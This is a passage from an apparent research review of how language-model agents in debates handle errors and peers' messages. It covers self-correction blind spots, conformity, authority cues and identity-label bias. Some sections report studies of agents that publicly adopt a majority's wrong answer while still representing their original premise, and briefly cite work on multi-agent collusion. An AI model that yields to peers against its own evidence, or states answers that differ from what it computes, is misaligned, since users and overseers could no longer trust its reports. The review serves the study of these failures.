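In a 2026 revision of the paper, Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Ordinary collections of example conversations contain almost no text in which a writer makes a mistake and then fixes it, while the data for reasoning models contains many such corrections. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such examples cut its blind spot by 76 per cent, and reasoning models have little or no blind spot. Tsui also found that two models' internal activity differed consistently depending on whether a mistake was in the user's message or the model's own reply. Shifting the activity towards the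 "user" pattern made the models correct more of their own mistakes. "Wait" barely shifted the activity in that direction, so it appears to work by a separate mechanism.

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose that the blind spot occurs when a disturbance in the model's internal state fails to die away over later steps. Their condition for a blind spot is ρ ≥ 1, where ρ is the factor by which the disturbance grows, and a word such as "Wait" must have a strength above (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) to overcome it. But that threshold is zero or negative whenever ρ ≥ 1, so any word with any effect would overcome the blind spot. This does not fit Tsui's finding that "But" and "However" work less well than "Wait". The explanation from training data has much better support.

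The 64.5 per cent is based on mistakes that Tsui inserted, many of which the model would probably not have made, so it is not the share of its own mistakes that a model misses. When models were shown mistakes that they had really made and left uncorrected, but that were now presented as coming from outside, they fixed only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. The rest may reflect gaps in knowledge, which changing the label would not fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model, and suggests that stronger models' remaining errors are "deeper" and harder to fix. If so, a peer that is a copy of the same model may catch few of an agent's real mistakes, even though it reads them as someone else's work.

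Tsui's two conditions also differ in more than the label, because the model replies to a message containing the mistake in one and continues its own reply after the mistake in the other. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, reduced this problem by asking for the same check every time. They left a wrong claim in the agent's earlier reasoning and, in some runs, added an exact copy labelled as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. In ten of twelve settings, the most effective label had a statistically significant effect, raising the rate at which agents explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. GPT-4o's rejection rate on maths problems, for example, rose from 40 to 90 per cent when the copy appeared as a user message.

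Each setting had only 30 problems, and the added copy also singled the claim out. In a test with Qwen2.5-72B, setting the claim apart without a role label accounted for part of the increase. The agents also often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so relabelling improved error reporting more than it improved answers. In a group, though, an agent that works around a mistake without reporting it leaves the mistake in the transcript for its peers to read.

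One possible response to these results is to have agents review their work in a fresh session, where they receive it as outside input. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this but did not measure whether any benefit comes from avoiding the blind spot. Other researchers have swapped the labels on answers in debates or looked for self-attribution bias in models that monitor actions.

### Errors that lead to more errors

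An agent's uncorrected mistake can also make new mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a running-sum task. Each model had a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, it received a word, looked up its number and added it to the total so far. A turn counted as accurate if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an old error did not automatically count against later turns.

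Accuracy still fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier outputs so that a chosen proportion of the totals were wrong. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, presumably because the input had become so long. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier totals were wrong. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and they suggest that a model trained to predict likely text predicts more errors after a history full of them. Larger models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families were no less affected than smaller ones.

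A small loss of accuracy per step can greatly shorten the task a model is able to complete without a mistake. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 34 when p is 0.98.

Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in models that reason before answering, which fits Tsui's results. But the choice-supportive bias in o1-preview and evidence from ordinary conversations give reason to doubt that reasoning stops an agent's earlier outputs from influencing its later ones.

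### When an agent's old replies help

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) had four models answer the later messages in 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, with different amounts of history. A GPT-5 judge compared the answers. Replacing each old reply with a one-sentence summary gave answers of comparable or better quality in three of the four models. Removing the old replies but keeping the user's messages usually lowered quality modestly, and removing the whole history lowered it much more.

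The old replies matter so little partly because 36.4 per cent of users' later messages were new requests that made sense on their own. The replies helped most when the user was following up, such as by asking the model to correct one of several references it had listed.

Keeping earlier replies in the input also caused errors. Huang and colleagues had another model check 729 turns by GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched on, for anything wrongly carried over from an earlier reply. It flagged 104 of them (14.3 per cent). In one conversation, a user who had received code for UMAP, a data-plotting method, asked for a different method, t-SNE. The new code had a bug because it kept a UMAP setting. The model wrote correct code when the earlier reply was left out of its input.

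The three most common kinds of carry-over accounted for 96 of the flagged turns. When the researchers replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96, so length alone does not explain it. But this result is less impressive than it looks, because a model can hardly repeat a mistake from a reply that is no longer there, and some of the errors might have disappeared in a second run even with the old replies left in.

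*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, on tasks whose answers a program could mostly mark as right or wrong. Each model received the details of a task over several messages. The researchers then replayed the user's messages with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". Average scores rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, scores rose by 0.069 with this short replacement and by 0.068 when it was padded to the length of the original replies, so the content of the earlier replies, not their length, had lowered the scores.

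That small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, where earlier drafts may have given the model something to build on. Across all tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.149 lower without its old replies. On tasks graded pass or fail, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The overall gain is also small compared with the drop from receiving a task in pieces, which was 0.137 to 0.224 depending on the model, so on balance the models' own replies can explain only a modest part of that drop.

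Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the same task given in one message, and replaced one reply at a time to find out which replies had made the results worse. In 63.7 per cent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements are probably due to chance, because the researchers compared each replay with the original run, not with an unedited replay, and there were about six replays per conversation. If a failed task had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding on any rerun, six reruns would produce at least one success 47 per cent of the time. Results did vary between runs. When the researchers ran 60 of the most influential replacements three times each, the direction of the effect stayed the same in only 43.

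More than half of the replacements made no difference, and about a tenth made the result worse. The effect of replacing a reply was almost unrelated to how close the reply was to the end of the conversation, so discarding the oldest replies first would not reliably remove the harmful ones.

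## When does a peer's message change an agent's answer?

An agent that changes its answer after reading a peer's message may have decided on the new answer before writing any of its supporting reasoning. Batra and colleagues tested how often this happens.

The study tested three open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) on 2,400 questions about knowledge and reasoning, moral and political values, and whether to help with risky requests. Three copies of one model debated each question over three rounds, with a reflection control of the same length.

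### Forcing an early answer

The test starts from a finished reply in which an agent changed its answer to a question with fixed options.

1. The researchers give the model the same input again, including the peers' messages, but delete everything the agent wrote in reply.
2. They add the words that open the final answer line, so that the next token should be the letter of an option.
3. They read the probability of each letter. If the most probable letter is the answer the agent eventually gave, that answer was already fixed before the agent wrote any reasoning.
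4. They repeat the test with the first 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the agent's reasoning put back.

In debate, 65.4 per cent of Qwen's changed answers were determined before it wrote any reasoning, compared with 52.4 per cent of Llama's and 48.5 per cent of Gemma's. In reflection, the figures were 22.3 per cent for Qwen, 35.4 for Llama and 12.6 for Gemma. Lower figures are expected in reflection because an agent that has read nothing new can change its answer only through new reasoning or random sampling. The gap between debate and reflection is therefore a better measure of the effect of peers' messages. It was 43 percentage points for Qwen, 36 for Gemma and only 17 for Llama.

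Written reasoning still mattered in many cases, since about a third of Qwen's changed answers and half of the other two models' were not settled before the reasoning began. But few agents can have leaned towards a peer's answer after reading it and then reasoned their way back to their own. When agents kept their answers, the early test gave the same answer 97 to 99 per cent of the time.

In tests with Qwen, Batra and colleagues also replaced the agent's reasoning with other text. Neutral filler made little difference, but reasoning that the model had written for another question cut the gap between debate and reflection from 43.0 to 4.6 points. They conclude that arbitrary reasoning does not preserve the effect of a peer's message. However, the gap narrowed mostly because reflection corrected more answers, with the share rising from about 22 to 48 per cent. The unrelated reasoning may have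 made the agent less likely to stick to its previous answer. If so, this control is weaker evidence about peers than the size of the drop suggests.

### Copying or understanding

When the early test already gives the new answer, the agent's own written reasoning probably didn't produce the change. The agent may still have understood the peer's argument, because a model computes an internal state for every token it reads, and each layer can combine information from earlier tokens. It could therefore check a peer's multiplication while reading it.

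A peer's reasoning moved agents towards its answer more than the bare answer did. In Qwen, the answer alone shifted the adoption margin by 0.59 logits, which multiplies the odds of the peer's answer by about 1.8. The reasoning alone shifted it by 1.31 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 3.7, and the whole message shifted it by 1.95 logits. If agents only copied, the answer alone should have had about as much effect as the whole message. Gemma was much easier to move, at 5.23 logits for the whole message, and the reasoning again had more effect than the answer. On questions about values, reasoning accounted for 66 to 70 per cent of the combined effect in all three models.

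This is evidence against pure copying, but weaker than it looks. Batra and colleagues removed only the final answer line from the peer's reasoning, and a worked solution often states its result earlier. Some of the 1.31 logits may therefore come from an answer that was still in the text.

An agent can also respond to reasoning without judging whether it is sound. GPT-4o adopted wrong answers more often when Hao and colleagues added a false argument. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) found that a reason with even less substance had a small effect. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, they gave 23 open models four scripted peers who all named the same wrong answer. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the models switched to that answer on 22.8 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly alone. This rose to 24.9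 per cent when each peer added that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", and fell to 18.6 per cent when each peer claimed to be "absolutely certain".

Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models treat a stated reason as evidence and stated confidence as grounds for suspicion. But the models were responding to an added sentence that only looked like a reason. Researchers could test for understanding by running the early-answer test after sound and flawed arguments for the same option. An agent that understood the arguments should shift further toward that option after the sound one.

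### Track record and status

Agents also respond to what they are told about a peer. Batra and colleagues described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record "on questions like this". The table shows how far each change in the description moved the adoption margin, in logits.

| Model | Professor instead of member of the public | Strong record instead of poor record | Professor with poor record instead of no description |
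|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.077 | +0.560 | −0.203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.011 | +0.876 | −0.985 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.793 | +1.905 | −0.966 |

Track record mattered more than status in all three models, and a professor with a poor record influenced each of them less than a peer with no description. The title had little effect on Qwen's answers, although the model's internal state carried information about it. Given one case with a professor and one with a member of the public, a simple classifier reading that state could tell which was which about 85 per cent of the time.

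The agents sensibly preferred a relevant record to a title, but they could not check either. Whoever writes a peer's description can therefore raise or lower its influence without changing its argument.

Job titles had a somewhat clearer effect in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), which tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each agent saw six scripted peers, three of whom gave the right answer while the others each gave a different wrong one. Agents lost 20.6 per cent of their right answers when one peer was labelled as, say, a "team leader", up from 15.6 per cent without the label. Agents also switched to the answer endorsed by authority figures 28 to 30 percentage points more often when there were five authority figures instead of one. That comparison exaggerates the effect of titles because the labelled peers all gave the same answer, so the number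 of peers backing it also rose from one to five.

### Blocking the path from the peer's message

Batra and colleagues then investigated how a peer's message affects the answer. The main candidate is attention, which lets a model use earlier tokens while processing a later one. They blocked attention from every later position to the disagreeing peers' messages and measured how much the messages' effect shrank. They expressed this as a percentage of the reduction they got by replacing the messages with filler.

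The block removed 132 per cent of the effect in Llama, 117 per cent in Gemma and 80 per cent in Qwen. Figures above 100 mean that the block moved the margin further than the filler did, and the researchers read them as "all of the effect". Some of the effect probably remained in Qwen because 24 of its 32 layers carry information from earlier text in a running summary, which has no attention links to block, although the three models differ in other ways too.

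Blocking attention only at the position where the agent gives its answer removed much less of the peers' influence. Most of that influence must therefore enter at positions between the peers' messages and the answer, which then pass it on. This fits the early-answer test, since the model has already processed much of the message before it starts to reply. Blocking attention to an equal stretch of the agent's own previous reply increased the peers' effect by 14 per cent in Qwen and 20 per cent in Gemma, which suggests that the agent's own words had been weakening that effect.

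### Agents that give in but keep their premise

An agent that adopts a peer's answer may still work out the intermediate fact that led to its original answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for such facts inside four open models. They used statements that take two steps to complete, such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". The agent needs to identify Spain before it can answer Madrid, but nobody in the transcript mentions Spain. The agent first completes the statement correctly on its own. Three scripted peers then give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent completes the statement again.

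Just before the agent writes its second answer, the researchers record the model's internal state at an intermediate layer, a list of numbers h. At the last layer, a model turns such a list into a score for every token by multiplying it by a matrix W. Applying W directly to an earlier layer, a method known as the logit lens, can give poor results because the layers may encode information differently. The Jacobian lens corrects for this with a second matrix J, which holds the average effect of a small change at that layer on the last layer:

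scores = W · norm(J h)

Here, norm is the model's usual rescaling step. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes the lens as picking up information that a model does not output but could if asked. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the lens works best in intermediate layers, because early readings are noisy and late ones mostly reflect the output the model is about to produce.

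Ni and Zou count a hit when "Spain" is among the 100 highest-scoring tokens, out of at least 128,000. They subtract the hit rate for an unrelated country and average the result over layers they chose in advance. A reading of 0.85 therefore means that the hit rate for the original premise was 85 percentage points higher than for the unrelated country. The table gives readings only for agents that gave in.

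| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Premise reading, answer visible | Premise reading, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Hiding the agent's earlier answer made three of the four models yield more to their peers. In Qwen3.5-4B, replacing one short statement with "(answer submitted)" produced a very large change. Kumaran and colleagues measured the same tendency in Gemma 3, using an invented adviser. Llama yielded less with its answer hidden. The reason is unclear, but Llama was also the only model tested in a chat format, with the peers' statements in the user's turn.

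Agents in all four models still represented the premise when they couldn't see their earlier answers, so they must have worked it out again from the question while stating the majority's answer.

This does not show that they privately believed the old answer, because an agent that had come to accept Rome as the capital of Spain would still represent Spain. The two Qwen models probably did not come to accept Rome, because they gave in only 0 and 6 per cent of the time when the peers named the right country and the wrong capital. Gemma may have, because it gave in 24 per cent of the time, almost as often as under ordinary pressure.

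Ni and Zou also tried pushing the model's internal state towards the original premise. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely continuation in 41 per cent of tests, compared with 8 per cent when they pushed towards an unrelated premise. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19 and 9 per cent, and in Gemma and Llama the push had no effect. They chose the strength of the push after seeing which worked best, so the Qwen figures are probably somewhat too high.

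A low reading is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a given answer whatever they believed, the reading fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero in the others. The order gave them no reason to change their minds, but they may not have worked out an answer of their own. Llama's reading of 0.03 is therefore not evidence that the peers had persuaded it.

The lens did not improve group decisions either. Copies of each model debated freely, and Ni and Zou tallied the answers the lens ranked highest instead of the answers the copies stated. In the first round of revision, the lens-based vote was 2 to 8 points less accurate than the stated vote for every model.

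*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) studied a similar gap through behaviour alone, by giving agents private opinions that went against a group norm. Most agents conformed in public, and in six of eight models, conformity fell by less than 10 percentage points after they heard another agent object. GPT-4o was the main exception, with its conformity falling from 87 to 58 per cent.

### Agents that argue but keep their answers

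In Qian's debates, the models' stated agreement changed a great deal, but their answers hardly changed. Committees of two or three models discussed 50 survey questions on social and political issues. Some committees contained only GPT-5.6 models, and others mixed model families. For each turn, a member received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to stress-test every position, or no instruction about tone.

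Depending on the committee, members reported strong agreement with the previous message in 71 to 96 per cent of friendly replies and 10 to 19 per cent of hostile ones. Yet 92 to 97 per cent of their final choices matched their initial ones. In one exchange, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra, instructed to be hostile, attacked Inkling's claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling conceded the point and rewrote its reasons, but had no cause to change its answer.

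To see whether firmer opposition would change more answers, Qian ran 300 further cases in mixed pairs, with one member privately told to oppose the other's main conclusion. The share of recipients who said they leaned towards disagreement rose from 26 to 76 per cent, but the share who changed their option rose only from 6.4 to 7.7 per cent.

Members usually changed their answers when they fully conceded to a peer. When a member reported strong agreement after a peer had pushed back, it switched options in all 35 such turns in the GPT-5.6 committees and in 11 of 20 in the mixed ones. The self-reported labels were therefore informative about concessions, even though most changes in tone were unrelated to a change of answer.

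Several differences could explain why Qian's agents kept their answers when other agents changed theirs, including the number of opponents. The member in Qian's forced test faced a single critic. In Silent Dissent, a single peer moved agents only 0 to 10 per cent of the time, and the higher figures required three peers.

The agents also differed in how much of their own text they could see. Qian's members could see their initial answer and a paragraph of reasons for it. Once Qwen3.8-27B had stated an answer, its probability for that option rose from 45.9 to 93.0 per cent. Qian attributes the rise to merely having stated an answer. Some of it may have another cause, because the 45.9 per cent was measured with reasoning switched off, while the member had reasoned before choosing. But Qian's explanation fits the results from hiding earlier answers.

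The tasks and instructions also differ. A survey question has no correct answer for a peer to reveal, and an agent can accept a criticism of its reasons without changing its opinion. Qian's tone instructions covered how to treat the peer's message, so it makes sense that they changed the reported agreement most. The agents in Silent Dissent had at most 12 tokens to complete a factual statement, with no room to reply to anyone.

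Model choice surely matters too, but it is a poor explanation by itself. Llama-3.1-8B conformed 90 per cent of the time in Silent Dissent but showed no conformity in a voting task in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026). No study has varied all these factors together, so their relative importance is unknown.

### The cost of resisting peers

Making agents more stubborn could stop them from giving in to wrong peers too easily, but it may also make them reject good advice. Qu and colleagues found both extremes among the small models they tested. When all six peers agreed, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5 per cent of its right answers if the peers were wrong and corrected 98.2 per cent of its wrong answers if they were right. Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4 per cent of its right answers and corrected 5.0 per cent of its wrong ones.

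Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with a mixed group of peers, a unanimous wrong group raised harmful adoption by 47.3 points, while a unanimous right group raised beneficial adoption by only 18.8. (They count any change from right to wrong as harmful, even if the new answer is not the peers'.) But the mixed group already favoured the right answer, which had three votes while no wrong answer had more than one, so switching to six wrong peers was a bigger change than switching to six right ones. Without subtracting the baseline, agents lost 62.9 per cent of their right answers and corrected 51.5 per cent of their wrong ones. That difference is much smaller, and the questions they had got wrong were probably harder.

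Hussain and Nielbo's larger models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, were easier to correct than to mislead. When four peers unanimously gave the right answer, the models adopted it on 59.6 per cent of the MMLU questions they had got wrong. They lost far fewer of their right answers to wrong peers. Hussain and Nielbo call the share of right answers a model keeps its resistance, and the share of wrong answers it corrects its receptivity. They then tested whether added instructions could raise both, using MMLU, science questions from GPQA, and short factual questions from SimpleQA, which is not multiple-choice. Each cell below gives resistance, then receptivity, in per cent.

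| Added instruction | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 / 59.6 | 41.1 / 70.0 | 17.8 / 94.3 |
| Be a confident, independent expert | 79.4 / 50.1 | 49.1 / 59.2 | 23.2 / 87.9 |
| Reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8 / 44.3 | 49.4 / 54.0 | 27.8 / 86.3 |
| Change only for a specific reason | 79.8 / 48.9 | 45.7 / 58.8 | 22.9 / 88.7 |
| Reason step by step before answering | 77.5 / 61.8 | 45.8 / 60.0 | 23.7 / 86.9 |

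The instructions that demanded an immediate answer made models more resistant to peers' wrong answers but less receptive to their correct ones. On MMLU, telling models to reconsider reduced the loss of right answers by 7.9 points but also reduced corrections by 15.3 points. Telling them to change only for a specific reason did no better, although Hussain and Nielbo wrote that instruction to avoid the trade-off. Hao and colleagues' warning against conformity had the same weakness. A model that can't check an answer must rely on its own leaning and its peers' claims, and an instruction can change how much weight it gives each without showing which is right.

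The trade-off also appears across tasks with no added instruction, as resistance falls and receptivity rises from MMLU to GPQA to SimpleQA. Within MMLU, models conformed least in the subjects they knew best (a correlation of −0.92 across 57 subjects). A model's size was unrelated to how often it conformed. An agent can reasonably rely more on others when it knows less, but it will then accept their mistakes as readily as their corrections.

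Step-by-step reasoning appeared to be the only exception. It raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 in the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. It made no clear difference in the 37 subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing the overall pattern, but a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

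The gain in receptivity may have little to do with peers. All but one of the models gave their first answers without reasoning, and none of the 19 conditions had them reason without input from peers. The models might have made some of the extra corrections alone if they had been allowed to reason. The accuracy gain is useful either way, but the experiment cannot show that reasoning made the models better at recognising good advice.

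In Qu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning cut harmful adoption from 63.9 to 36.5 per cent when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, but it also made agents less likely to correct their mistakes. The agents reasoned before seeing any peer's message and could still see that reasoning when they answered again. Qu and colleagues suggest that agents with a wrong answer kept following their earlier argument. Hussain and Nielbo's prompts, in contrast, never showed a model its first answer.

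Asking agents to reconsider after they had responded to their peers did not make them more selective. Harmful adoption fell to 41.2 per cent, but beneficial adoption when all peers were right also fell, from 52.7 to 33.4 per cent, mainly because agents went back to their first answers.

Both studies recommend checking peers' answers against something outside the exchange. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a fact or running a program would raise both resistance and receptivity, even when a model cannot derive the answer itself. They have not tested this.

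## Does it matter whether a text is labelled as the agent's own?

A debate prompt usually labels the agent's own text, and earlier experiments give conflicting results on whether the label matters. Gemma stopped favouring its earlier answer when Kumaran and colleagues attributed it to another model. In Ni's test, however, a full worked solution helped the agent keep a right answer about equally well whether or not it was labelled as the agent's own. Neither experiment had the agent read a real peer's reply next to its own, as agents do in a debate.

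### Belief counts and identity weights

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) model that situation mathematically in *When Identity Skews Debate*, extending the model in their earlier *Debate or Vote*, which treated an agent's own answer and its peers' answers alike. The agent has a positive number, here called a belief count, for each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. (Formally, the agent draws probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these counts as parameters, then draws an answer from those probabilities, which on average gives the same shares.) After each exchange, the agent adds a weight w_self to the count for its own last answer and a weight w_peer to the count for its peer's.

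Choi and colleagues define two measures, both restricted to cases where the agent and its peer disagreed. Conformity is the probability that the agent's next answer is the peer's last one. Obstinacy is the probability that the agent repeats its own. If b_self and b_peer are the belief counts for the two answers before the exchange, and T is the total of all counts after it, then

Conformity = (b_peer + w_peer) / T

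Obstinacy = (b_self + w_self) / T

Conformity − Obstinacy = (b_peer − b_self) / T + (w_peer − w_self) / T

The gap between the measures therefore has a belief part, which depends on how plausible the agent already found each answer, and an identity part, which depends only on whose answer it was.

Suppose an agent has belief counts of 4 for its own answer, 2 for its peer's and 2 for a third, and weights of 1 for itself and 5 for its peer. The total after the exchange is 14. Conformity is (2 + 5)/14, or 7/14, and Obstinacy is (4 + 1)/14, or 5/14. The agent follows its peer more often than it repeats itself, although it began with twice as much belief in its own answer as in its peer's. The gap between Conformity and Obstinacy is 2/14, the sum of a belief part of −2/14 and an identity part of +4/14.

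If the agent instead gives both texts a weight of 3, Conformity is 5/14 and Obstinacy is 7/14, so the gap is just the belief part, −2/14. The Identity Bias Coefficient is the gap with labels minus the gap without them, which here is 2/14 − (−2/14), or 4/14. The coefficient is positive when the labels shift weight towards the peer, which Choi and colleagues call sycophancy, and negative when the labels shift weight towards the agent itself, which they call self-bias.

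The coefficient equals the identity part only if removing the labels leaves the total weight unchanged. If both weights in the example fell to 1, the total would be 10, and the coefficient would be 2/14 + 2/10, or 0.34 instead of 0.29.

### Removing the labels from a debate

Choi and colleagues then estimated the coefficient for five open models. Five copies of a model debated, and each read one other copy's reply. The normal prompt labelled the agent's previous reply as its "most recent opinion" and the peer's reply as another agent's opinion. The anonymous prompt listed both replies in random order as opinions from agents. The table gives the gap between Conformity and Obstinacy after one exchange, first with labels and then without. The question sets are graduate-level science (GPQA), professional medicine from MMLU, sentence completion (HellaSwag) and school maths (GSM8K).

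| Model | GPQA | MMLU medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.124 / 0.026 | 0.151 / −0.157 | 0.261 / 0.009 | 0.169 / 0.089 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.005 / −0.082 | −0.082 / −0.067 | 0.036 / −0.064 | −0.302 / −0.157 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.392 / 0.061 | 0.435 / 0.027 | 0.507 / −0.032 | 0.124 / −0.096 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.298 / 0.036 | 0.608 / 0.024 | 0.392 / 0.081 | 0.036 / −0.054 |
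| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.040 / −0.036 | 0.236 / 0.036 | 0.180 / −0.069 | 0.190 / 0.111 |

The gap was largest for Qwen2.5-32B on medicine. With labels, it took its peer's answer in 80.0 per cent of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2 per cent. Without labels, the figures were 51.2 and 48.8 per cent, and the gap fell from 0.608 to 0.024. The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations, so deference to peers was far more common than self-bias. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B. On GSM8K, it kept its own answer in 53.5 per cent of disagreements and took its peer's in 23.3 per cent, giving a coefficient of −0.145. On medicine, its coefficient was a negligible −0.015.

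Without labels, any model should produce a gap near zero in this test, however badly it judges content. The two replies come from copies of one model and appear in random order, so nothing distinguishes the agent's own reply from its peer's, and on average the agent must choose each equally often. Choi and colleagues take the near-zero gaps as a sign that agents had begun to judge content rather than identity, but only the gap with labels is informative.

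Some of the gaps without labels are far from zero, and these must reflect chance or some difference between the two replies that was still visible in the prompt. For Mistral on GSM8K, about half the self-bias remained without labels. These gaps also distort the coefficient. Llama's coefficient on medicine is 0.307, about twice its labelled gap of 0.151, because its unlabelled gap was −0.157.

Besides changing the labels, the anonymous prompt changes which replies the agent is asked to consider. Both versions end by asking the agent to consider "these agents' opinions" and give an updated response, but the phrase refers only to the peer in the normal prompt and to both replies in the anonymous one. An agent that followed this instruction would lean towards its peer in the normal prompt, even if it had no preference about authorship.

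In one medical case, Llama-3.1-8B deferred to its peer's answer even though both agents' arguments supported its own. Llama had correctly attributed an infant's persistent diarrhoea to a temporary lack of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer also blamed the milk sugar in the infant's formula, but chose the option for fructose intolerance. In the labelled debate, Llama repeated its correct reasoning and reached the right option again, then cited the peer's point about milk sugar and switched to the peer's wrong option. With the labels removed, it kept the right answer.

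When Qwen2.5-32B agents answered medical questions, removing the labels cut the rate at which correct agents switched to a wrong answer after reading a peer's wrong answer by 64.3 per cent. The rate at which wrong agents corrected themselves after reading a peer's correct answer fell by only 14.9 per cent. Overall accuracy still hardly changed in the three models Choi and colleagues compared, perhaps because agents disagreed on too few questions for the improvement to show. Their mathematical model predicts no systematic gain, since removing a label adds no evidence about the answer.

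That model fits the debates fairly well. For Qwen2.5-7B, it gives a labelled gap of 0.483 on GPQA, where the observed gap was 0.392, and 0.452 on medicine, where the observed gap was 0.435. This is a modest test, because Choi and colleagues fitted the weights to data from the same debates. The weights also vary with the conditions of the debate. The coefficient rose in the second round, and for Qwen2.5-7B it fell on all four question sets when an agent faced four disagreeing peers instead of one.

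### Swapping the labels on the same text

Batra and colleagues found that labels had the opposite effect. They took debates in which an agent disagreed with a peer and swapped the reply labelled as the agent's own most recent opinion with the one labelled as the peer's, without changing the wording of either. They also varied whether the agent's own slot came before or after the peers' replies, to separate the effect of the label from that of position.

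Labelling a reply as the agent's own instead of the peer's raised the log-odds of that reply's answer by 0.75 in Qwen3.5-9B, 1.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.30 in Gemma-4-E4B. These shifts multiply the odds by about 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7. Changing the reply's slot shifted the log-odds by no more than 0.03 in any model. Because the two replies' labels are swapped, each label shift combines the effect of one reply gaining the agent's own label with the effect of the other losing it.

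Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, also found that labelling a text as a model's own makes it more persuasive to that model, even when the text argues against the model's current answer. They instructed seven models to write arguments for wrong options on MMLU questions. In a fresh session, each model answered the question and, if it was right, read one of its own arguments and answered again. Some prompts didn't attribute the argument to anyone, while others attributed it to the model itself, in an earlier session where it was asked the same question.

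On average, models abandoned 48.7 per cent of their right answers when the argument was anonymous and 55.7 per cent when it was labelled as their own. The rate rose in every model, including from 39.3 to 54.3 per cent in Qwen3.5-9B and from 23.4 to 30.4 per cent in GPT-5.1. Llama-3.1-8B's rate could barely rise because it was already 97.3 per cent with anonymous arguments.

Labelling the argument as the model's own also implies that the model once reached a different conclusion on the same question. The model might reasonably treat that as a sign that its current answer is unreliable, although Nikeghbal and colleagues had in fact instructed it to argue for the wrong option. They also had no condition that attributed the argument to another named model, so some of the increase could come from the argument having any stated author.

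### How both results could be true

The debate studies do conflict, because they measure much the same thing. Choi's agents were copies of one model, so an agent's replies and its peer's were equally good on average, and a labelled gap above zero means that the peer's label had more influence than the agent's own. Batra's swap tests the same effect by moving texts between labels. Differences between models can't fully explain the conflict, because Llama-3.1-8B was in both studies and favoured its peer on all four of Choi's question sets but its own label in Batra's test.

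Timing is the most promising explanation. Choi and colleagues counted the answers agents gave after writing out their reasoning, while Batra and colleagues read the answer probabilities before agents had written anything. In their early-answer test, reasoning mostly moved agents away from their previous answers, and about half of Llama's switches were settled only after it had begun to reason.

A rough calculation shows that this could reverse the result for Llama, so that the same agents favour their own answers before reasoning and their peers' answers afterwards. On medicine, Llama took its peer's answer in 54 per cent of Choi's disagreements and kept its own in 39 per cent. If about half of those switches were settled before the reasoning began, the peer's answer was ahead at that point in only 28 per cent of cases. If the agents that switched later were still leaning towards their own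 answers then, the agent's own answer was ahead in 65 per cent.

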